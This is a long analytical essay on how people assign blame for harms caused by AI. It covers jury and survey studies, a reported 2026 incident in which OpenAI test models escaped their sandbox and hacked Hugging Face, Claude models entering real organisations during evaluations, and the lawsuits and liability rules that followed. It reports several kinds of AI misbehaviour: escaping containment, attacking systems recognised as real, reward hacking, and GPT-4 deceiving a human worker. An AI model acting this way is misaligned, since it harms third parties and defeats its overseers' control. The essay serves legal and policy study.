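Seeing a mind in AI predicted blaming it weakly, if at all, in Nguyen and colleagues' study. They asked their jurors how far the AI systems they use in daily life can plan and control themselves, and how far those systems can feel pain and pleasure. The correlation with blaming the system was 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for feelings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Both results are compatible with no relationship. If people did blame machines because they believed machines have minds, a regulator that wrote about a model's intentions would encourage that blame.

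This doesn't settle the matter, because the questions were about the jurors' own AI systems, not the one that deleted the shop's data. A juror could think their own chatbot is mindless but that the system in the story knew what it was doing. Two-thirds of the jurors also gave the lowest possible answer to both questions about feelings, which left little variation to correlate with anything.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked about the system in the story and found a stronger link. In the first of three studies, 180 people read about wrongs based on real events, such as a photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas, and divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. The more mind they saw in the AI, the more they blamed it and the less they blamed the company. But on average they assigned the AI only 8% of the responsibility, compared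 with 40% for the programmer and 35% for the company.

Joo then tried to make people see more of a mind in the AI. Some participants read a story about an AI with a name, a height, a dog and a favourite film, while others read the same story without these details.

| | How participants gave blame | Blame on the AI, without and with the human details | Blame on the company, without and with the human details |
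|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (163 people) | Separate ratings from 1 to 7 | 2.4 and 3.0 | 5.6 and 6.0 |
| Study 3 (101 people) | Shares adding up to 100% | 5.8% and 10.2% | 29.5% and 23.2% |

The human details increased blame on the AI in both studies, but blame on the company fell only in Study 3, where the shares had to add up to 100%. When people could rate each party freely, they blamed the company slightly more, although that difference could easily be chance. The evidence for the fall in Study 3 is also weak. Joo used a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in only one direction. The result only just passed, and would have missed the usual threshold in a two-tailed test.

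So blame may behave like a fixed sum mainly when researchers require participants to divide a fixed total. American juries that divide fault work under the same constraint, because their shares must add up to 100%. The way the questionnaire is designed could therefore matter in a real trial, at least if jurors were able to assign a share to the machine.

Earlier research had shown that people blame machines. Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, describe an experiment in which people blamed a human-like robot for a failed task more than a machine-like one. In another, people gave more of the blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when that behaviour had not affected the result.

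In 2018, Daniel Shank and Alyssa DeSanti studied how people judged AI in stories based on publicised failures. According to Nguyen and colleagues, people thought the AI had acted more wrongly when the story described a moral violation, but did not think the same of the organisation, programmers or users behind it. Shank and DeSanti also found that people who saw more of a mind in the AI blamed it more. They measured this belief without trying to change it, so they couldn't tell whether it caused the blame. Joo designed experiments to test whether it did.

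Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer came closest to testing mens rea. In 2021, they told roughly 500 people about a human, a company or a robot that knowingly risked serious harm, and people attributed fairly similar states of mind to all three. Later researchers summarise the results on blame differently. Nguyen and colleagues write that blame was relatively similar for the three agents, while Carro and Lagnado, whose own experiments appear below, write that the robot received less.

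In a related experiment with about 350 people, Kneer and Stuart found that the more sophisticated an AI system was, the more blame moved from its user to the system. This is some of the most direct evidence that attributing a guilty mind to a machine can reduce the blame on a human, though in this case the human was the user or owner, not the company that built the system.

None of these studies tested whether ordinary talk about AI is enough to change people's minds. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half read versions that often described AI in human terms, saying, for example, that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do". The other half's versions referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them".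 Before and after reading, participants ranked how responsible the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI were in several short stories.

The wording made no measurable difference. Hou and colleagues calculated that, for the user, the developer and the AI alike, the results fitted "no effect" better than a small but meaningful effect by a factor of more than six. For language models alone, the evidence was clear for the developer but inconclusive for the user and the AI. A further 97 people read articles warning about the dangers of AI and became more negative about its effect on society, so a single reading session can change some opinions. But it did not noticeably change how they ranked the user or the developer.

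This is good news for anyone who wants to describe AI systems in everyday language. But the articles were about AI in general, and everyone read the same wording in the stories about harm. A regulator's official finding that a particular model meant to mislead it is much more specific and might have more influence.

People may also blame a machine for reasons that have little to do with whether they think it has a mind. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024) describes two studies built around a mushroom-picking game in which an AI makes mistakes. People blamed the AI less when it explained its classifications. How much they blamed each party depended on whether they thought that party could and should have prevented the mistake. Seeing a mind in the AI was linked to blaming it only indirectly.

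Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern for the people in their cases. When a juror thought one party had more of a duty or ability to prevent the harm than another, the juror assigned that party at least as much fault 84% of the time. This suggests that in the regulator's case, people may care more about whether the developer could have caught the forty false answers than about whether the model meant them.

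### When the AI chooses the crime

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied what the AI decided for itself. In five online studies, British and American participants read about a bank that loses millions of dollars after an AI system, or in one study a person, hacks its customers' accounts. They rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so blaming one party more did not force them to blame another less.

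The table gives the average blame in two of the studies. Each of the first three groups had between 50 and 60 people, and each of the last two had about 80.

| What happened | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack the bank | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| The AI chose both to seek money and to hack the bank | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
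| The user told the AI to hack the bank, and the developer had ignored its own test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| The user asked for money, the AI chose to hack the bank, and the developer had not tested it properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

People blamed the user much less when the AI chose the crime, but the user had also done much less in that case. Someone who asks for money is less culpable than someone who orders a bank robbery, whatever happens next, so the lower blame doesn't necessarily mean that the AI shielded the user.

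The third row better tests how a machine's own aims affect blame. The user told the AI only that he hoped to pay for a political campaign. The AI concluded that money would increase its own influence and decided to get some. This is close to what people mean when they say a system has its own intentions, yet the AI and the user each received almost the same blame as when the user had asked for money.

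When the AI chose the crime, adding a careless developer to the story reduced blame on the user from 50 to 36, although this version also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised. Blame on the AI did not change significantly. People blamed the developer heavily in both versions, and about equally for releasing a system it knew to be dangerous and for failing to test it properly. Criminal law would usually treat the first as recklessness and the second as at most negligence.

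These results count against the idea that people blame the developer less once they believe an AI has chosen to do wrong. From the fourth row to the fifth, average blame on the AI rises by about 20 points, and blame on the developer does not fall. But the developer's conduct also changes between the two rows, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the AI's choice.

Carro and Lagnado think their results run counter to the responsibility gap. That goes too far, because the gap is about who deserves blame, and a survey can show only whom people blame. The developer in the story had also clearly done something wrong. Matthias's argument is most plausible for a developer who took every reasonable precaution, and no group of participants read about a developer like that. If people blamed that developer as well, this would support Danaher's prediction that people will look for a scapegoat.

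In another of the studies, the AI and the human swapped roles. When the AI suggested making money and the human decided to hack the bank, participants rated the human's blame at 94 and the AI's at 26. An AI that made the same decision had received 74, so people held a human more responsible than a machine for the same choice.

The last study described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the crime, blame on the user was 28, compared with 50 in a different group that read about a single system, even though the user's actions were the same in both versions. If this result holds up, a company might reduce the blame on a human by describing its system as a chain of separate components, without mentioning intent. But the study did not include a developer, so it is unclear whether a company could protect itself this way.

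### Excuses by individuals and companies

People who have done something wrong have a reason to protect themselves that people reading about a stranger don't, so they may see the machine's role differently. In 2024, Mengchen Dong and Konrad Bocian reported that people held AI morally responsible for wrongs they had committed themselves but not for wrongs committed by others. Joo notes that in Dong and Bocian's work, too, the pattern was different when responsibility had to add up to a fixed total.

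*How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes research on marketing managers by Piotr Gaczek and Grzegorz Leszczyński. The managers felt more responsible, not less, when AI was involved in an ethically questionable decision. But a manager could feel responsible without admitting it to a regulator.

In a laboratory experiment published in 2022, Alexander Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl found that people who delegated a task to a machine escaped punishment for the resulting harm more easily than people who delegated it to another person. The result is important because participants decided on a punishment instead of just rating blame. The experiment studied people who chose to delegate, so it is more relevant to deployers and users than to developers. It also doesn't show that attributing intent to the machine helped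 the delegators. They may have benefited because the machine seemed to have no intent, while a human assistant could have refused.

Some companies publicly blame "the AI", but researchers seem to have collected such statements more often than they have tested how audiences respond to them. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says that the AI Incident Database has recorded formal public responses from developers and deployers since the beginning of 2023. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) includes a case in which Air Canada first admitted that its chatbot had given misleading information and later argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected that argument and awarded the customer about C$812.

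The closest experiments are about brands. *When Algorithms Fail*, an article in the *Journal of Marketing*, reports that consumers react less negatively to a brand when an algorithm causes a harmful error than when a person does. But they react more negatively when the algorithm seems more human, for example because it has a name like Alexa, according to TherapyToronto's *Study suggests consumers are less forgiving of brand failures*. A company would then protect its reputation better by calling the error a technical fault than by saying that its AI had decided to mislead people. This fits the worry that "language models are unreliable" could be a more successful excuse for a developer than "our model deceived us too".

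Interviews suggest that many people distinguish quite carefully between the parties involved. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of apologies by chatbots, treated the code, the programmer and the company as separate candidates for responsibility. Some participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) blamed the programmer, whom they saw as the cause of anything the technology did. Others blamed the person talking to the AI, and one said, "You can always just walk away". This resembles the moral crumple zone but is milder, since the person closest to the machine is blamed for not leaving.

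### From blame to damages

Fairly good evidence shows that some people blame an AI system when given the option, and that not all of that blame shifts to the deployer when the option is removed. This evidence doesn't show that a developer would pay less if a court heard that its system had intended the harm. Nguyen and colleagues did not vary how they described the system's aims, and Carro and Lagnado varied the aims but did not ask about money.

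People may also divide blame and payment differently. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gabriel Lima and others, in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more. They also cite research on actual jurors, who held companies to a higher standard than individuals but were suspicious of injured people who sued. That suspicion would make blame more likely to shift to the victim.

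Nguyen and colleagues tested whether jurors change their findings once they see what the findings will cost. In the last part of the experiment, a calculator showed jurors how their percentages of fault translated into dollars. Some jurors worked under rules with a sharp threshold, such as one that gives a victim nothing if they are at least half at fault. Only 10 of 258 answers under these rules crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 answers from jurors who had not been told about it. In one of the ten, the juror reduced the victim's share of fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to let him recover something.

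Jurors therefore seem unlikely to correct a shift of blame onto the victim just because they can see that it hurts the victim. Under a rule that denies compensation to victims who are 50% at fault, even a small shift could matter a great deal. A victim whose share of the blame for a $100,000 loss rose from 45% to 50% would receive nothing instead of $55,000.

A direct test would give two groups of jurors the same facts about the regulator's case, including which tests the developer had skipped. An expert would tell one group that the model had given false answers in order to get its licence, while the other group would hear only that the answers were false. Both would then decide how much the developer should pay customers of a bank that criminals had robbed with the model's help. If the first group awarded less, that would be a reason to keep findings about intent away from juries. It could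 also award more, because a company selling a system that schemes against regulators may seem more dangerous than one whose system makes mistakes.

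## The 2026 intrusions by AI models and the dispute over who was to blame

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses on its public models to measure the most they could do. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

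Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent had broken in and said that it had told law enforcement. The company did not yet know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said that the models were its own. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, strongly believed that there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

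Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. On 30 July it disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests.

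The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that it was inside a real company's system, but carried on. Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

### How the companies described their models

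OpenAI (2026) announced its incident in a short post on 21 July and gave a much longer account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of event it was | An "unprecedented cyber incident" | "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" |
| What the models were after | They were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and went to "extreme lengths" | They did what the test asked, with no sign of "a goal of its own" in any model |
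| What part people played | The models took "dangerous actions that no human directed" | Anthropic approached the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" |

A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and its task, so Anthropic mostly blamed how people had set up the test.

The descriptions differ partly because the events did. OpenAI's models worked hard to get out, while Claude used a connection people had left open by mistake and mostly assumed that the real systems it found were part of the exercise. But both companies also chose what to emphasise. Anthropic could have led with the four runs in which Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognised as real, although in two of them it had persuaded itself that the company must be part of the exercise.

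Each choice of words could protect its company in a different way. If an event is called unprecedented, people are less likely to think anyone should have seen it coming. By calling the event an "operational failure", Anthropic admits to an ordinary mistake but protects the reputation of the models it sells. The research on brands described earlier suggests this is the safer choice with customers. Anthropic's acceptance of responsibility is also narrower than it sounds, because it concerns the repairs, and "as if" leaves open how much of the fault was Irregular's.

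OpenAI's August account says far more about the models' aims than its July post did, and it is also much more critical of the company. It quotes the models' reasoning at length and describes agents that shared out work, bargained and called themselves a "swarm". OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and admitted that in late May one of its teams had seen agents getting forbidden internet access. The company had software to monitor its models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the software would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

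### Whether the models acted alone

Two days after the first announcement, NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* quoted two researchers who seemed to disagree. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, thought attributing the attack to an independent AI agent made things easier for OpenAI. He pointed out that switching off particular safeguards was "a human decision". Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies cybersecurity at Georgetown University, thought the agent had carried out the hack "all by itself", as far as anyone could tell, and that no language model had shown so much autonomy in a cyberattack before.

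Both can be right, because Cools was talking about who created the danger and Shea-Blymyer about who chose the target. Shea-Blymyer compared the test to locking a student in a room with orders to be as bad as possible, then leaving for the weekend. The student gets out, works out who must have the answers, and burgles the teacher's house. The burglary was the student's idea, but most of us would still question the teacher's conduct.

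The evidence for autonomy is fairly strong. *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's briefing (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), reports that Hugging Face described about 17,000 actions with little or no human direction. Cools also said that the system had followed specific instructions, which is hard to maintain given the logs that OpenAI published a month later. One agent wrote that its instructions were to exploit the test's target, "not external HF", and that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to join, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical". A model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what caused its behaviour, but these logs do show that the attack was different from the task.

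Cools's main point still holds. OpenAI later found that giving a model ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test more than a hundredfold. Training also mattered. A training run that contributed to the main model rewarded attempts to cheat by probing the test system, and those attempts became more common during the run. Although nobody at OpenAI chose those attempts, its staff chose what to reward and how closely to check how the models earned those rewards.

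The models' autonomy does change how culpable the staff can be. An engineer who had ordered an attack on Hugging Face would have intended it. As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI's engineers intended no attack, so they were reckless or negligent at worst. This difference has little to do with the models having aims, because the engineers would be in the same position if a software bug had sent the test's attacks to the wrong address.

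### Whose intent counts under the hacking statute

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US federal law against hacking. Its central offences require intentional access to a computer without authorisation. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986, partly to spare people who access someone else's files by mistake. Delangue's remark about malice would not settle a case, because a hacker with friendly motives can still intend to break in. But nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to access Hugging Face's servers.

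A prosecutor might turn to the Act's recklessness provision, which applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. Cohen and colleagues think a company could face "a plausible theory of recklessness" under this provision if it disables safeguards on a very capable model and leaves it some connection to outside networks. That seems too quick, because the provision requires the reckless person to be the one who intentionally accessed the computer. A similar rule for burglary would cover a burglar who recklessly knocked over a server in an office he had broken into, but not a landlord whose recklessness let him in, and OpenAI looks more like the landlord. A neighbouring provision requires no fault about the damage, but it also requires intentional access.

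The nearest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted it to spread unnoticed, but it multiplied faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage. The appeals court disagreed, holding that intent to access the computers without authorisation was enough.

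Morris's program carried on without him, much as OpenAI's models did, and that did not excuse him. But he had written it to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI had told its models to attack targets inside a test. The precedent prevents someone who intended a break-in from blaming the program for how far it went, but it can't be used to establish intent where nobody meant to break in. Another case that Cohen and colleagues cite has the same problem. A judge allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that caused unintended damage to a car, but Porsche had meant to send the update.

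When Cohen and colleagues wrote in August, no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out an intrusion. The model's own intent would not be enough under present law, which applies to people and organisations. A court could in theory attribute a model's intent to the company, as courts often do with an employee's. OpenAI would then be at legal risk over the agent that described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" shortly before the agents continued. Anthropic might be guilty over Opus 4.7, which had concluded that its target was real, but innocent over Mythos 5, which had mistakenly concluded that its target was not. Such a rule would give companies a perverse incentive to build models that assume everything is a simulation.

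The staff are more natural candidates. If engineers had watched agents break into outside systems in June and had restarted the tests in July, practically certain that it would happen again, a prosecutor could argue that they intended the access. But OpenAI says that the team that saw warning signs in May was separate from the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July, and that those leaders did not realise how much the agents were communicating. In a 1987 case about the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees had known, but courts have been much more reluctant to combine several people's states of mind into an intention.

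Hugging Face could sue for its losses under the same Act, but it would have to prove the same violation. The Act, which was written for hacking, also rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software, so it probably doesn't cover OpenAI if the company was merely careless. This leaves an accountability gap in the Act, and lawyers have already begun looking for ways around it in other laws.

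### The nonprofits' suits

On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court. California's hacking law requires only that someone "knowingly" accessed a computer without permission, which is easier to prove than intent. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges the agents themselves knowingly accessed Hugging Face. LASST also alleges that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", meaning they suspected the truth and avoided finding out.

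The allegation about the agents' knowledge helps LASST only if a court counts that knowledge as OpenAI's. The word "agent" makes this sound easier than it is, because in law an agent is a person who acts on another's behalf, while in computing it is a program that carries out tasks. The allegation about employees doesn't depend on what the agents knew. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. The signs that one team saw in late May are probably the best public evidence for this. But if the people in charge really missed their importance, that sounds more like carelessness than wilful blindness.

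LASST also relies on a California statute that bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. LASST still has to prove that someone at the company knew.

LASST was not hacked itself, but it says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. It is suing OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST wants an order against further unauthorised access and no damages. Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, is not a party to the suit and would receive no money if LASST won. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

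In November, four more nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX together. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that all five know that their systems "do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions". The nonprofits accuse the companies of carrying on even though they knew they lacked control, whereas Matthias thought that a maker's lack of control over a learning machine was an excuse.

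### How California used the models' behaviour against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. At a press conference he rejected the idea "that we can pass off the blame to machines", according to Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as "science fiction fantasies", but it also alleges that OpenAI was well aware that its models often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to complete their tasks.

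These statements are consistent, because attributing bad aims to the models adds to the developer's fault. If a bank leaves a man it knows to be a thief alone in its vault and he empties the deposit boxes, the bank can't defend itself by proving that he meant to steal. Proving it would help the customers, whose case is that the bank knew what he was like. Similarly, California describes the models' conduct as deceptive to show that OpenAI should have expected trouble and prepared for it.

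The state also alleges that the models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". These claims are compatible because, as Matthias's critics argued, a company can foresee a kind of harm without predicting the particular event. OpenAI was testing hacking ability with safeguards reduced, so hacking was a natural concern. Its best defense is probably that it had tested the barriers around the models, and that the models got past them by using flaws nobody knew about. The strength of that defense depends on what OpenAI had noticed beforehand. According to the California Attorney General, it "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. Ignoring such signs is considerably worse than missing them, and the state will presumably try to find out which OpenAI did.

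A description of the models as deceptive counts against OpenAI only if the company had reason to believe it before the attack. Much of what OpenAI published in August came from re-examining old records with improved tools. The state also emphasizes OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents would be very damaging if OpenAI knew about most of them before July. If it found them only by searching its records afterwards, they are stronger evidence about its monitoring than about what it foresaw.

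OpenAI and the state also disagree about whether the company's own monitoring caught the activity. In July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered it. The state alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. According to the timeline OpenAI gave in August, an internal alert on 19 July led its staff to make the connection with Hugging Face the next day. Even by that timeline, OpenAI noticed about a week after its models had got in.

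California's two main claims do not require it to prove that OpenAI intended to hack anyone. One is unfair competition, which here includes misleading the public about how safely the company ran its tests. The other is public nuisance, which covers things that endanger a whole community, such as a polluted river. Knowledge can still matter in a nuisance case; in a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that the manufacturers knew of the danger when they promoted the paint for use in homes. The state wants a court order, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

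OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It added that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta had said in September that his office was also looking very closely at Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*), so OpenAI may not be the only lab to face a suit.

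The reply may also harm OpenAI. If every major lab had identified the problem before July, it was foreseeable. OpenAI could still argue that it was as careful as its competitors. Courts consider an industry's usual practice, but they don't treat it as decisive. In 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though hardly any other tug owners supplied them.

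## Legal rules that keep liability on people when a system acts on its own

The tug owners had to pay because they had failed to take an obvious precaution. When an AI system does something nobody asked it to do, it can be much harder to identify a precaution that someone failed to take. Legislators and courts still have several ways to keep people liable, which differ in what a victim has to prove and in whether the system's intent matters.

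Suppose a property company uses an AI system to run the heating in a block of flats and tells it to keep costs down. The system reports on a city safety form that no carbon monoxide alarm has gone off in the past year, although its log shows three alarms. The city therefore sends no inspector, and a leaking boiler poisons a tenant, who spends a month in hospital. Nobody at the property company or the system's developer told it to lie or knew that it had.

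### Barring the excuse

Since January 2026, California has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). LASST cites this statute, which lawyers usually call AB 316 after its bill number, against OpenAI.

The tenant would still have to prove an ordinary claim. To hold the company or the developer liable for negligence, she must show that it owed her a duty of care, breached that duty, and injured her as a result. The system's intent is irrelevant to that claim.

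The excuse that a system acted on its own seems to have been a weak defense to begin with. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had won with it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) called it a "theoretical defense" that would probably fail in California even without the bill.

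The exceptions may matter more than the rule, since defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other "person or entity". The version these committees analysed had no such exceptions. TechNet, a technology trade association, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that it might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system, even evidence on those three questions. Senate amendments then removed the opposition, according to the Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor from one of the bill's sponsors.

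The developer can no longer tell the tenant that it is not responsible because the system lied on its own. It can still argue that it was not careless in failing to check, because nobody could have foreseen that the system would lie on a safety form. Some legislators seem to have wanted to rule out both arguments. The Assembly's judiciary committee expected defendants to argue that an AI system had acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose", but the final text still allows that argument.

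Allowing the second argument is fair to a developer that took every reasonable precaution. But under AB 316, as under the no-transfer rule for weapons, a defendant can still use the machine's behaviour as evidence of what the defendant could not have known.

That evidence may not be very persuasive. To show how unpredictable AI can be, the Assembly committee described a system that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was training on a boat-racing game, which found that it could score more by driving in circles and crashing into other boats than by winning the race. In another example, GPT-4 told a worker it had hired online that it was a person with a vision impairment, so that the worker would help it pass a test meant to keep out bots. The tenant's lawyer could use the same examples to show that developers have known for years that AI systems may pursue a goal by unexpected or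 dishonest means.

Both sides probably exaggerated what the bill would do. TechNet warned that the bill risked imposing strict liability, but the tenant has to prove as much as she did before. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, complained that legislators were barring a defense before deciding when victims may sue. On the other side, the Children's Advocacy Institute argued that injured people would have no recourse if companies could blame their machines, because an AI system has no insurance or bank account. It also predicted fewer motions and appeals, but lawyers may spend the time saved arguing about foreseeability, as they will in California's suit over the "entirely foreseeable" attack on Hugging Face.

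AB 316 could be more useful when a jury divides the blame. In California, each defendant pays for a victim's pain and suffering only in proportion to its own fault. If a jury could put 30% of the fault on the heating system, the tenant would lose $150,000 of a $500,000 award. AB 316's exception for comparative fault covers other persons and entities. An AI system is presumably neither, so the defendants should not be able to ask the jury to assign it a share. They could still ask the jury to blame the tenant for ignoring an alarm, and the mock-jury experiment suggests that some jurors would add the system's share to hers.

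### Treating the system like an employee

If a caretaker had lied on the form, the property company could not defend itself by proving that it had hired and supervised him carefully. The tenant would only have to prove that the caretaker had wronged her in the course of his job. If courts treated the AI system like the caretaker, evidence that it had read the alarm log and lied to avoid a repair bill would help her claim against the company, so attributing intent to the system would increase the company's liability.

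The increase can be larger than the employee's own share of the fault. American law generally makes an employer "liable for the entire share of comparative responsibility assigned to the other", as Nguyen and colleagues quote from the Restatement (Third) of Torts. Panella (2021) applied the idea to a car accident in Philadelphia in *Spencer, K. v. Johnson C. (opinion)*. A trade union had lent a car to an employee. Her husband, who was drunk and had a suspended licence, drove it into Keith Spencer on a pedestrian crossing and left him permanently disabled.

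The jury awarded Spencer almost $13 million. It put 36% of the fault on the husband, 19% on the employee and 45% on the union, according to Eckert Seamans' *The Superior Court of Pennsylvania's Interpretation of The Fair Share Act* (2021). In Pennsylvania, a defendant normally pays only its own share, but a defendant at least 60% at fault can be required to pay the whole award. At 45%, the union would have owed about $5.8 million. The appeals court added the employee's 19% to the union's share, which raised it to 64% and made the union liable for the full amount.

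Suppose a Pennsylvania jury assigned 45% of the fault to the property company for never checking the alarm log, 19% to the AI system for lying about it, and 36% to a boiler repair firm that has since gone bankrupt. If the law treated the system as an employee, the company would have to pay for everything, including the bankrupt firm's share. If the law ignored the system's 19%, the tenant might recover less than half of what she lost.

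For the analogy to work, a court would first have to accept that a machine can commit a tort. The Assembly committee also asked whether the owners of a rogue system would argue that it had acted outside its duties. That argument should fail for the heating system, because filling in safety forms was part of its job and employers are liable even for some conduct they have forbidden. It would be more plausible if the system had broken into a stranger's bank account. If a court accepted it there, the rule would fail when the system had acted most independently.

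It is also unclear whether the employer is the property company, which put the system to work, or the developer, which trained it. Hilbert considers agency law, the law about people who act for others, well suited to deployers, but doubts whether it applies to the developer.

Vicarious liability can even protect a company's reputation. In *Diaz v. Carcamo*, the California Supreme Court held that once an employer admits it is liable for any careless driving by its employee, the victim can no longer pursue a separate claim that the employer was negligent in choosing that driver. If courts applied this rule to AI, a company could agree to pay for whatever its system did and avoid a trial over its own failure to test it. The tenant would get her money, but the court would never decide whether anyone at the company deserved blame.

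Courts have so far found simpler ways to hold companies to account. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-price flight for his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required him to apply before flying. According to the tribunal that heard his claim, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal thought this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity.

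That argument would have been weak even for a human clerk, since employers are responsible for what their clerks tell customers. The tribunal called the chatbot "just a part of Air Canada's website" rather than comparing it to a clerk, and held the airline responsible for everything on the site, so it had no reason to ask what the chatbot knew or intended. The comparison to a website works less well for a system that does more than provide information, such as one that controls a boiler.

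In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen candidates, and that all of them rejected him. In 2024, a federal court in California let part of his discrimination suit go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated the work of rejecting candidates to it. The court did not decide that Workday had discriminated. But under this theory, the company that supplies the software can be held liable without treating the software as an employee. The claims that went ahead concern the effects of the screening, so Mobley doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

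When both the supplier and its customer can be liable, someone has to decide how much each pays. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a law Colorado passed in 2026 divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases by how much each was to blame. For harms by generative AI, they suggest instead letting a victim recover full damages from any company or user who failed to take reasonable care. The tenant would then not have to pursue a bankrupt firm, but the rule would not help her if everyone had taken reasonable care.

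### Treating the system as a defective product

Strict product liability can help even then. The tenant would have to prove that the system was defective and that the defect injured her. She would not have to prove that anyone was careless, or why the system gave the false answer. A heating system that hides carbon monoxide alarms is dangerous whether it does so to save money or because of a programming error, and the manufacturer is liable either way. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Roger Traynor, a California judge, reasoned that the manufacturer can insure against such injuries, so that their cost is "distributed among the public as a cost of doing business".

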